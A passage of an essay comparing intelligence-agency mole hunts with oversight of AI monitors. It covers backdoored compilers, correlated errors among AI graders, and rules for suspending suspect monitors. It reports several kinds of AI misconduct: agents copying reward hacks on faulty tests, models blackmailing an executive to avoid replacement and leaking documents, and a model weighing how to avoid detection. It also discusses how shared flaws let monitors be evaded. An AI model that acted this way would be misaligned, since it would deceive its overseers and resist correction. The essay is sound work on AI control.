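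James Angleton often said afterwards that a deception operation needed access to the enemy's communications. He also admired how the British had kept the secret to very few people and given them almost a veto over other intelligence work, and he arranged similar secrecy and powers for his own staff at the CIA. But as far as the public record shows, he did not have the kind of access to KGB messages in the 1960s that had kept the British from fooling themselves.

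### The supplier of the machine

A codebreaking machine, a log or a scanner can act as an overseer, and somebody can compromise it before the user buys it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and the BND had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could break the codes much more easily. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

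A customer could test a Crypto AG machine and find that it turned a clear message into apparent nonsense, but that test couldn't reveal a weakness known only to the designers. Buying more machines didn't help either, because a government that supplied its army, embassies and foreign ministry with separate Crypto AG systems still depended on one supplier.

Questioning the staff would not have exposed the secret, since most of them didn't know it. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and interrogated him for months, but he had nothing to confess. In much the same way, questioning an AI model would not expose a backdoor that the model cannot detect. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. They relied on their own equipment, which carried other risks but protected them from this one.

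### Why reading the source code isn't enough

Unlike Crypto AG's customers, software buyers can sometimes read the source code, the version of a program that people write. A program called a compiler has to translate it into machine code before a computer can run it. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why a compromised compiler can go undetected in any inspection of the source code.

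Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it makes that program accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice the alteration, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates a new version of itself. The attacker can then remove every trace from the source code. People who build a new compiler from the clean source will use the old compiler to do it, so the new one will be compromised too.

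David Wheeler, a computer scientist, published a remedy in 2005 called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second, independent compiler and works like this:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The resulting program will have different machine code from the suspect, since the two compilers translate in different ways, but it should do the same job.
2. Use that new program to translate the same source code again.
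3. Have the suspect compiler translate its own source code, and compare the two results.

If the suspect compiler does only what its source code says, it does the same job as the program from the first step, so their outputs should match exactly. If the suspect compiler has been adding something, the outputs will differ.

Each compiler must always produce the same output from the same input, or harmless differences will spoil the comparison. Somebody still has to read the source code, because a match shows only that the machine code corresponds to it. But the independent compiler can be slow and full of faults, and could even contain a different backdoor, as long as its flaws don't affect this particular translation. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in matching ways.

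Developers can use this method on the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the programs that store logs and count alarms, but not on the model itself. A model has no readable source code that specifies what it should do, and two training runs rarely produce identical models, so developers can only compare how different models behave.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A second model from a different company would be a powerful check if the two models made independent mistakes. Several recent studies have measured how independent such mistakes are.

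*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Among 71 models and about 14,000 questions from another collection, it happened 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to almost every question they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

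This affects models that grade other models. When a grader makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct. As a result, graders overrated models weaker than themselves in a study by Kim and colleagues.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because they are both right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they coincide on 82% by chance. If they actually coincide on 91%, they have covered half of the remaining distance to perfect agreement:

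(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The researchers refined this measure to account for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were. They then applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. For instance, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba judged that a smaller Alibaba model was right 71% of the time and that a Llama model from Meta was right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Alibaba model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

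More recent work estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If k reviewers have an average correlation of r between their errors, the usual formula is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, using 1,000 examples that 100 people had already judged. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

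Some of those examples were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most of the 100 people wasn't always clearly mistaken. But on the examples where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. People share mistakes too, and by a rough estimate, ten of the human judges were worth between four and six independent ones.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little in Kohli's test, where the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and 0.44 between models from the same family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten other models, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

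A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single reviewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but when only one did, the others usually outvoted it. This is an argument for letting a single reviewer raise an alarm.

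The average correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how often all the members of a larger panel fail together. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10 out of 100 acts of sabotage, and each pair misses 4 in common. All three might miss the same 4, or they might have no misses in common. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and reports a test of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs was 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

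These studies mostly used exam questions and measured unintentional mistakes. They show that monitors are likely to share weaknesses, and an adversary who finds a shared weakness can exploit them all. They provide much less evidence about deliberate compromise. An employee who secretly trains a hidden loyalty into one company's model has no obvious way to put it into a competitor's, unless one model is trained on the other's output or both are trained on the same poisoned data. A second model from another company may therefore protect against a disloyal insider better than these figures suggest.

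To check whether two monitors are independent, the developer can plant sabotage in real work, give the work to both and count how much of the sabotage both miss. It shouldn't rely on the monitors coming from different companies. Two monitors that each miss 17% of sabotage, as Anthropic's did in one test, would both miss about 3% if their errors were independent, but 8.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.4. Adding a simple program that blocks any change to the logs might help more than adding a third model. The program would catch far fewer kinds of sabotage, but it would block every change to the logs, whatever justification was given.

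### Cheating that spreads

Independent reviewers can lose their independence once they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test no correct solution could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

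Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The 7% also depends on how the task was described. A single sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. But seeing a cheat has an effect regardless of the wording. In a later experiment where 44% of agents cheated without any example, one accepted cheat raised the rate to 96%.

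Adding a reviewer helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, which is excellent by the usual standard. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated anyway. These agents may have taken the record as permission to cheat, or they may have learned from it how to cheat. Agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones, which suggests that permission mattered, but they still copied some rejected ones, so learning the method probably mattered too.

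Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had. Models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid studied one kind of task and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit also didn't last as long as one might infer from the 94%. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but a fresh agent that took over with only their notes was barely more likely to cheat than usual.

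The agents in these experiments were doing the work, not reviewing it. Nobody has shown that a reviewer who sees a colleague approve something dangerous will start to do the same, but it would be unwise to assume it won't. A developer can have each reviewer record its verdict before seeing anyone else's, and keep rejected work where other agents can't read it. If a reviewer finds that a colleague has wrongly approved something, the developer should correct the record at once. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a single line told agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so most of them still cheated.

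## Deciding how much suspicion to act on

Access lists, loyalty tests and extra reviewers rarely establish whether a particular person is a spy. They usually leave a service with a suspicion, perhaps a 2% or 20% chance that the person is one, and the service has to decide what to do before it can prove the suspicion right or wrong.

Let p be the chance that the person is a traitor, F the cost of acting against someone loyal, and M the cost of leaving a traitor in place. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when p is greater than:

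F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 100. A quiet change of duties that would harm a loyal person by 1 is justified once the suspicion passes about 1%, but a dismissal that would harm them by 50 is justified only above about 33%. The threshold also depends on the job. If the person could betray only a tenth as much, M would be 10, and even the change of duties would be justified only above about 9%.

### Why graded measures matter

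This formula holds only if the measure prevents all the harm, and few measures do. An officer in a new job can still sell what he remembers, as Edward Lee Howard did after the CIA dismissed him. The table uses invented figures, again with a total possible harm of 100.

| Measure | Cost if the person is loyal | Harm prevented if not | Best choice when the chance of treason is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 1.2% |
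| Change of duties | 1 | 80 | 1.2% to 37.5% |
| Suspension | 10 | 95 | 37.5% to 89% |
| Dismissal | 50 | 100 | Above 89% |

Each threshold comes from comparing a measure with the next milder one. A suspension costs a loyal person 9 more than a change of duties and prevents 15 more harm, so it becomes the better choice at:

9 / (9 + 15) = 37.5%

The threshold for dismissal has risen from 33% to 89% because managers no longer have to choose between dismissing someone and doing nothing. Milder measures therefore protect secrets and also make managers less likely to dismiss loyal people.

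Nobody can reliably measure the harm of a ruined career or an executed agent, so the exact percentages mean little. But the threshold for a change of duties stays low even if the figures are badly wrong. If the change harms a loyal officer five times as much as the table assumes, it is still justified once the probability of disloyalty reaches about 6%.

The joint CIA and FBI team of 1991 had a list of 198 names. If exactly one of those people was the mole, the average suspicion was 0.5%, too low for any of these measures. If the mole was on the shorter list of 29, the average was 3.4%, enough for a quiet change of duties. But moving all 29 officers at once would have been noticed, and it would have disrupted the work far more than 29 separate transfers. The team could have started with the few people it knew more about, such as Aldrich Ames.

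### How Ames kept his access

The CIA restricted the Soviet division employee who had inherited money, while Ames, who had money that nobody could explain, kept moving from one sensitive post to another.

In November 1989, a colleague reported Ames's wealth. Ames was then running the Soviet division's Western Europe branch, where he learned of nearly all the division's operations in the region. He later remarked that this was one of the last places to put a suspect. He then took over the Czechoslovak branch and asked to return to sensitive Soviet cases. His supervisor thought the request "brazen" and never answered it. Ames also volunteered to become deputy chief of the Moscow station but didn't get the job.

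In October 1990 the head of the Soviet division forced Ames out, partly because of the security concerns. Ames went to the Counterintelligence Center, where he could read about nearly every double agent the United States controlled. The head of his new group had heard only vaguely of the suspicions and considered the posting "manageable". In September 1991 the same division head let him return to lead a study of the KGB, which again gave him access to the division's staff and records. That December, 25 months after the original tip, he moved to the Counternarcotics Center. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, this was apparently the first move that took the suspicions into account.

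These transfers mostly solved a manager's problem with a poor employee, and nobody seems to have checked properly what Ames could read in the next job. If a change of duties prevents only 5 units of harm instead of 80, suspicion has to reach about 17% to justify the change. The change may also do harm by persuading people that somebody has dealt with the problem.

Poor records contributed to this. Ames's supervisors in Mexico City had advised against giving him another post in Latin America, but the managers who put him in charge of Soviet counterintelligence in 1983 knew nothing of his problems there. He received no official reprimand in his 31-year career.

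A CIA memo from December 1990 warned that Ames's superiors could not keep limiting his access without making him suspicious. Every member of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence nevertheless agreed that the CIA should tell a suspect's current and future supervisors about the suspicion, and review and limit what the suspect could read. These steps make it harder for a mole to keep his access, but each supervisor who knows might warn him, or treat the suspect unfairly if he is innocent.

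After taking over the case in 1993, the FBI chose to watch Ames while it gathered evidence. It tapped his telephone, and a search of his office in June found about 144 classified documents, most unrelated to his work. It postponed a trip, then arrested him in February 1994 because it couldn't delay his travel to a Moscow conference again without alerting him. Watching a suspect can produce the proof needed for a dismissal or a trial. It is reasonable only if the watchers also control what he can read, and Ames's access grew during those months.

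### Investigators' time

The formula treats each suspect separately, as though there were unlimited investigators. In 1988 the CIA's only investigator on the lost cases took about a year to find out where one employee's money came from. At that rate, he would have needed 29 years to check all 29 people on the list, and an average of 15 years to find the mole if the mole was equally likely to be anywhere on it.

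The order of the checks therefore matters. Suppose one suspect has a 10% chance of being the mole and would take ten months to investigate, while another has a 5% chance and would take one month. The investigator should start with the second, because that month has a 5% chance of finding the mole, compared with about 1% for a month spent on the first. Asking for Ames's bank records was a quick check of this kind.

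A service can also open cases faster than it closes them. If 12 new suspects appear each year and investigators can resolve ten cases, the backlog grows by two a year. Meanwhile, the suspects can't do some or all of their normal work, and their colleagues lose time answering questions about them. Raising the threshold for a full investigation shortens the queue but may leave the mole uninvestigated. It is usually better to run one quick check on everybody, such as a search for unexplained money, and fully investigate only the people it flags.

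More people would have helped too, but the CIA's investigators hesitated to ask the agency's own financial specialists for help, and were even more wary of the FBI. They feared outsiders would not understand the culture of the operations directorate, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs agents. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994) says the FBI was also unsure how much evidence it needed before it could take over a case from the CIA. The committee called the FBI's role "inexplicably passive". If the two agencies had agreed on a threshold in advance, the investigators would at least have known when to hand the case over.

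### Swings between laxity and excess

In November 1985, seven months after Ames began working for the KGB, the CIA's most senior counterintelligence officer assured the Senate committee that the agency had never found a real Soviet mole among its staff officers. He added, "We may have failed to find such an agent, but I doubt it."

The next year a presidential advisory board reviewed the Howard case. It partly blamed the Soviet division's inability to "think the unthinkable", namely that an operations officer might be a spy. William Casey, the CIA's director, wrote in a June 1986 memo that he was appalled by this attitude. He said the heads of operations and the Soviet division deserved censure, and ordered managers to be more alert. The Senate committee found little sign that the memo affected the search for the cause of the 1985 losses.

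Many people have explained this attitude as a reaction to James Angleton. James Woolsey, the CIA's director when the FBI arrested Ames, made a similar argument in 1994. The explanation is plausible, because officers who had seen colleagues lose their careers over Anatoliy Golitsyn's guesses had good reason to distrust the next mole hunter, but there is little direct evidence for it. The Senate committee's summary of the Howard review doesn't mention Angleton. The committee itself described a culture in which anyone who had got through training, a polygraph and a foreign posting became a "member of the club", and such a culture could easily have developed without Angleton.

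The FBI had no Angleton, but it was also very reluctant to suspect its own people. One FBI study in the late 1980s concluded that two spies had penetrated the bureau before 1964, but the FBI abandoned it in 1989 before it reached the recent losses. Another study examined more than 50 FBI operations that had failed since 1986 and suggested that a mole in the CIA was the more likely cause, but Robert Hanssen had betrayed most of the important ones.

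Angleton's surveillance of American dissidents also contributed to his fall. The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) reports that William Colby dismissed him after The New York Times exposed it. Some of the later caution may have come from that scandal rather than the mole hunts. Angleton probably made the CIA's reluctance worse, but ordinary trust between colleagues seems enough to explain much of it.

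After Ames's arrest the CIA became much stricter, and reportedly left several hundred officers with uncertain status because of unresolved polygraphs. If there were 300 such cases and each needed a month of an investigator's time, clearing them would have taken 25 investigator-years. If one of the 300 was a spy, the average suspicion was about 0.3%, far below the table's threshold for even a change of duties. Open-ended suspensions are especially hard to justify, because a long absence can end a career that a short one would barely damage.

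The FBI refused to introduce random polygraphs after Ames, then greatly expanded its testing after Hanssen. Before 2001, it had both trusted its own staff too much and pursued an innocent CIA officer with far too much confidence. The CIA also restricted an innocent employee while giving Ames new secrets. At either agency, becoming more or less suspicious in general would have corrected one mistake and made the other worse. Both needed better evidence about particular people and somebody willing to question their first impressions.

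### Limits on the investigators

The most important lesson Royden drew from the Angleton years is that no counterintelligence officer should have unchecked authority. Angleton's staff could read all the Soviet division's operational files, while the division couldn't see what the staff was doing. Shared authority protects loyal officers and good sources from one person's theory. But it also slows decisions and means more managers know about each case, and one of them might be a mole.

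He also recommends bringing in senior counterintelligence officers from other parts of the service from time to time, while keeping experienced people at the working level. A new chief finds it easier to drop a bad theory because he has staked less on it. But each new chief also learns the service's most sensitive secrets, and may not know enough at first to recognise a good lead.

Royden would never let a defector see a service's files beyond the information he supplied himself. This guards against wrongly suspecting loyal officers, as happened when Golitsyn used the files to accuse them, and against trusting a false defector, who could have sent the files' contents to Moscow. The service loses whatever a real expert might have spotted, but its officers can recover some of that by asking the defector specific questions.

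His last lesson is not to reach firm conclusions by reasoning without hard facts. He compares Angleton's certainty with the American judgment in 2002 that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Following this rule too strictly would protect moles, since the first sign of one is often only a pattern of losses. In March 1993 the joint team inferred, largely from such a pattern, that it was "virtually certain" the KGB had penetrated the CIA. The pattern justified searching for a mole, but it would not have been enough to justify dismissing any of the roughly 40 people on the list.

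John Hart's study of the Nosenko case shows why agencies need written criteria for acting on suspicion, though Royden's lessons don't include them. The CIA had none for judging defectors. Written criteria make it harder to change the standard to fit a suspect, and they stop managers from quietly ignoring evidence against a friend. But a mole who reads them learns how to stay below the threshold.

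### The recommendations after Hanssen

In 2003 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations to the FBI. The table groups related recommendations and adds the main error each guards against and the likely drawback of adopting it.

| Recommendation | Guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A permanent unit that looks only for moles in the FBI | Missing a mole | Its staff may feel they have to find one |
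| 2. A senior post in counterespionage for someone from the CIA or another agency | Both errors | Another person knows the most sensitive cases |
| 3–4. Prosecutors join once there is a suspect, and lawyers who prepare wiretap applications can question the agents and see the source material | Accusing the wrong person | Slower cases and more people who know of them |
| 5. More recruitment of hostile intelligence officers | Both errors | Money, and the risk of planted information |
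| 6–7. Tighter control of what sources report, and of what agents tell them | Losing secrets to a mole or a false source | Analysts and sources have less to work with |
| 8–9. One central collection of adverse reports, and a record of every security violation | Missing a mole | Rumours about loyal staff stay on file |
| 10–11. Thorough background checks and yearly financial disclosure | Missing a mole | Privacy and staff time |
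| 12. Random polygraphs | Missing a mole | Many false positives |
| 13. Extra checks on people with unusually broad access | Missing the most damaging moles | The burden falls on people whom the FBI most needs |
| 14–15. Monitoring of computer searches and tracking of documents | Missing a mole | Slower work, and alerts that somebody must read |
| 16–17. Security inspections and training | Missing a mole | Staff time |
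| 18. Managers who question their investigators and tell prosecutors about weaknesses | Accusing the wrong person | A timid or disloyal manager can stop a good case |
| 19. Damage assessments by another agency | Understating the losses | Outsiders learn more secrets |
| 20. Suspects must stay out of the investigation | A mole steering his own case | The team may lose people who know the files |
| 21. Proper supervision of staff on loan to other agencies | Missing a mole | Managers' time |

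Most of these recommendations would help to catch a spy, but only a few would have done much for the innocent CIA officer. That emphasis is understandable after Hanssen, but it risks another swing toward too much suspicion. The recommendations that protect innocent people also depend on outsiders getting the full facts. The FBI managers who doubted the case against the CIA officer expected the Justice Department to decline it for lack of evidence, but the report the department received included none of their doubts. Outside review can therefore make things worse if insiders are less careful because they expect someone else to object.

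The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) describes why wiretap applications had been unreliable. In the 1990s, the lawyers who drafted them were overloaded and dealt with a supervisor at headquarters rather than the agent on the case, and many applications omitted critical facts. By 2007, the lawyers could talk directly to the agents and were taking a more assertive role in investigations.

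The FBI had also made progress on most of the other recommendations. It had written rules on what agents could tell defectors, started regular reviews of staff on loan and centralised management of espionage cases. Between 2001 and 2005, the number of people subject to its security polygraphs rose from 550 to 18,384. If they reacted at the rate the Defense Department has reported, testing each of them once would give investigators about 600 people to look into.

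The FBI still had no central collection of adverse reports. Several offices shared the work, and whether a report reached the people looking for moles depended too much on managers' personal relationships, so the inspector general asked for written procedures. The FBI's new information security plan also did not address employees removing paper documents from headquarters, as Hanssen had done for years.

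The FBI had set up a unit to look for moles but gave it two other programmes to run, and at first rejected the advice to let it concentrate on moles. The Justice Department's inspector general worried that the other work would leave the unit too little time to look for patterns in failed operations. After the 2007 review, the inspector general reported that the FBI had agreed to a dedicated unit and to the senior post for an outsider. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the FBI said it continued to agree with all the original recommendations, without mentioning that it had at first rejected the one on the dedicated unit.

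The case of Leandro Aragoncillo had tested the reforms in the meantime. He joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst in July 2004, after passing a polygraph. His credit report showed heavy debts and a large recent payment, but the FBI did not follow up. On 5 November a colleague saw that he had searched the case system for "Philippines" and "corruption", although his group worked on terrorism. She knew he had just visited family in the Philippines, and she told the office's security officer that day.

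The security officer doubted that anything was wrong, because anyone walking past could see Aragoncillo's screen. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the officer never considered checking the log of Aragoncillo's searches. On a call about four months later, immigration officials asked about Aragoncillo's involvement in a Filipino's immigration case. The security officer was on the call but did not connect the question with the earlier warning, and headquarters passed the matter on as possible misconduct unrelated to security. Aragoncillo printed or downloaded 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines, 37 of them classified secret, and sent them to current and former Philippine officials. The FBI arrested him in September 2005.

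The colleague's report was too weak to justify a suspension, but checking the log would have taken little time and done a loyal analyst almost no harm. If that burden is 0.1 and the possible harm from a spy is 100, a 0.1% chance that the analyst is a spy is enough to justify checking. The training had worked, since the colleague noticed something odd and reported it. The security officer apparently saw no option between dismissing the concern and accusing Aragoncillo.

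### Who may suspend an AI monitor

An AI developer should decide how much suspicion to act on before it suspects any of its monitors. Simply switching a monitor off can be dangerous, because the models it was watching may keep running unchecked. An adversary could also try to get a monitor switched off by making it look compromised. Anyone who suspends a monitor must therefore also start a substitute or stop the risky work.

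The table suggests one set of rules, which a developer would have to adjust to its own risks.

| Measure | Who can order it | Evidence | Time limit | Work in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs and test a copy | Anyone on the security team | One unexplained miss or a colleague's concern | One day | Everything continues |
| Add a second reviewer | The engineer on duty | The same miss recurs when the team replays the session | One week | Risky steps take longer |
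| Suspend the monitor | The engineer on duty, with an outsider's agreement within a day | An unexplained change to its settings, or misses that depend on a particular signal | Three days, which an outsider can extend once | A substitute takes over, and a person approves steps that nobody can undo |
| Retire the monitor | A senior manager, after outside review | A confirmed compromise, or no innocent explanation by the deadline | Permanent | A replacement takes over, and the team rechecks past approvals |

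An "outsider" is someone who neither built nor runs the monitor. One person can suspend the monitor, because a delay could do harm, but that person should not be able to extend or end the suspension alone. Another AI model may raise the alarm and switch to the substitute monitor for an hour, but a person should decide what happens next. Otherwise a compromised model could remove sound monitors by raising false alarms about them.

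After a single miss, the developer should test the monitor rather than suspend it. Suppose one monitor in 1,000 is compromised, a compromised monitor always lets through a certain kind of action, and an honest one misses it 17% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the monitor is compromised is about 0.6%. If a suspension costs $20,000 in delayed work and a compromised monitor could do $10 million of damage, the formula gives a threshold of 0.2%. Since 0.6% is above that threshold, the developer would suspend the monitor after every such miss, and suspensions would soon take up most of its time. Testing the monitor by replaying the session on fresh copies costs far less.

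Work can continue if people check only the most important actions. Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 actions a day, 200 of which are irreversible. At three minutes each, checking those 200 takes ten hours, which two people can manage in a day. Checking all 10,000 would take 500 hours. The substitute monitor can handle the rest, and the developer can review or reverse those actions later. The developer should also test the substitute regularly to find out before an emergency whether it shares the original monitor's flaw.

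The outsider needs to see the evidence directly and talk to the people who gathered it. The investigators should have to list the weaknesses in their case and any innocent explanations they haven't ruled out. If the investigators can't keep up with the suspensions, the developer should add staff or run more of the low-effort tests first, before so many suspended monitors are waiting that it has to choose between stopping work and letting the work continue unwatched.

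When the deadline passes without an answer, the developer can keep a suspected monitor out of service and use another one, but it shouldn't treat a human reviewer that way. A suspected employee should be moved, on full pay, to work without sensitive access, and the new manager should know exactly which systems are off limits. If investigators have found no stronger evidence by an agreed date, the employee should get the old job back and face the same random checks as everyone else. This will occasionally return a traitor to a sensitive post, which is another reason to limit what any one reviewer can approve alone.

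## How AI overseers differ from human officers

Models differ from people in what they are owed when under suspicion. They also differ in other ways, some of which weaken methods that intelligence services depend on.

### The case for treating models as insiders

Graves bases the comparison on the position a model holds. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that within a couple of years AI would help the agency's analysts draft their key judgments. A model in that job would choose which reports an analyst reads first and which look important, so it could distort a judgment without stealing anything. Kim Philby had similar influence, because he knew what British and American intelligence suspected and which sources they valued. Graves also cites Israel's failure to foresee the attack of October 1973, though that is an example of bad judgment rather than disloyalty.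 Israeli analysts had ample warning but assumed Egypt would wait until it had air superiority.

She proposes an AI counterintelligence officer who would work for the agency, not for the companies that supply the models. This officer would track which data each model used and which reports it influenced, and check whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. The officer would also re-examine every model periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff, and would expect most oddities to have innocent explanations.

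Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human insiders. Models already run on classified American networks, but most of the government's insider-threat rules refer only to people. The Pistillo memo recommends testing each model in the conditions where it will work, monitoring it continuously, limiting the harm it could do if testing and monitoring failed, and deciding in advance which behavior would lead to it losing access. The memo is right that the harm could be the same, but methods for finding disloyal people may not work on models.

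Steve Kelly joined the FBI at the end of 2001 and worked there for 22 years. In *Control & Computer Security*, a conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, he described which practices might carry over to AI. Agencies keep vetting people after hiring them, because marriages fail, debts grow and employees become disgruntled. Kelly said a large organisation should assume that it already has a hostile insider and have a small team looking for one. That team should be somewhat independent of the security department, much as a company keeps its auditors apart from its managers. These practices are well established, but when Shlegeris asked whether the American government was good at stopping insiders, Kelly said he didn't think anybody knew.

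### The experiments behind the comparison

Both papers rely on experiments that Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described in June 2025. In these experiments, 16 models from several companies controlled the email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. In another, the model received an email from a supposed rival company requesting confidential documents. Every model sent them at least some of the time, though it had no proof that the email was genuine.

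The researchers had deliberately ruled out harmless options. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone and only one leaked anything, once in 100 runs. Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use at the time. At least one milder case has occurred since. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls this case a warning sign.

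The 2025 blackmail rates no longer describe current models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but this is weak evidence about how it would act elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had trained the model on very similar scenarios, and that it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of awareness that it was being tested.

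Training can improve a model's character more broadly, in a way that no intelligence service can change an officer's. In experiments on the older Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own dilemmas, reduced misbehavior just as much and led to better results on a wider assessment.

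### Copies share a compromise

If an agency has 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of being a mole, it should expect about ten moles, and the chance that it has none is 0.004%. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a monitor that has a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw from training, the expected number of compromised copies is also ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are compromised and a 1% chance that all are. The useful base rate is therefore the share of models that are compromised, regardless of how many copies of each are running.

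That base rate is very hard to estimate. The FBI can look back on perhaps 100,000 agents, but a developer may have released only a few dozen models. Even if it somehow knew that 50 models in a row had been sound, the true rate could easily be several percent. At a rate of 6%, 50 sound models in a row would occur about 5% of the time.

Testing is more worthwhile for AI overseers than for human officers, because whatever a developer learns about one copy of a model applies to the rest. Shlegeris compares a model to an employee who lives for a million years, so that an employer could reasonably spend a thousand years running sting operations on them. But discovering a problem is also much worse. An agency can move a single officer it suspects, while a developer that suspects one copy has to suspect them all, and Shlegeris points out that it is hard to fire everybody at once.

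Copies of an AI overseer are more like separate officers when the danger is hijacking, because an attack on one may leave the others unaffected. A developer therefore needs a second base rate, for hijackings, and can estimate that one from a large number of sessions.

### Tests nobody could run on people

The FBI would not normally try to tempt a randomly chosen employee into selling secrets. Kelly says it would need reasonable suspicion first, partly because employees have constitutional rights and a sting might induce someone to commit a crime they would never have considered. Stings are also expensive. A model has no such rights, and running another test on it costs little.

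If a compromised monitor gave itself away in only one realistic test in 100, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 independent tests:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

This assumes that the monitor can't recognise the tests and that the tests include whatever would make it misbehave. A monitor with a backdoor will pass all 500 tests if none of them contains the signal that triggers it.

Kelly gives airport security as an example of an easy test to set up. The agency tries to get forbidden items past its own screeners and counts how many the screeners find. Checking whether a monitor notices planted sabotage is similar. Testing whether the monitor would help an adversary is much harder, because the testers don't know what the adversary would ask for or how.

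### Reading a model from the inside

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to put them into words. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

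The descriptions have revealed things that the models did not say. When Claude was tested on whether it would do something destructive while programming, they showed Claude suspecting that it was being tested 16% of the time, though it never mentioned this. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1%. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection.

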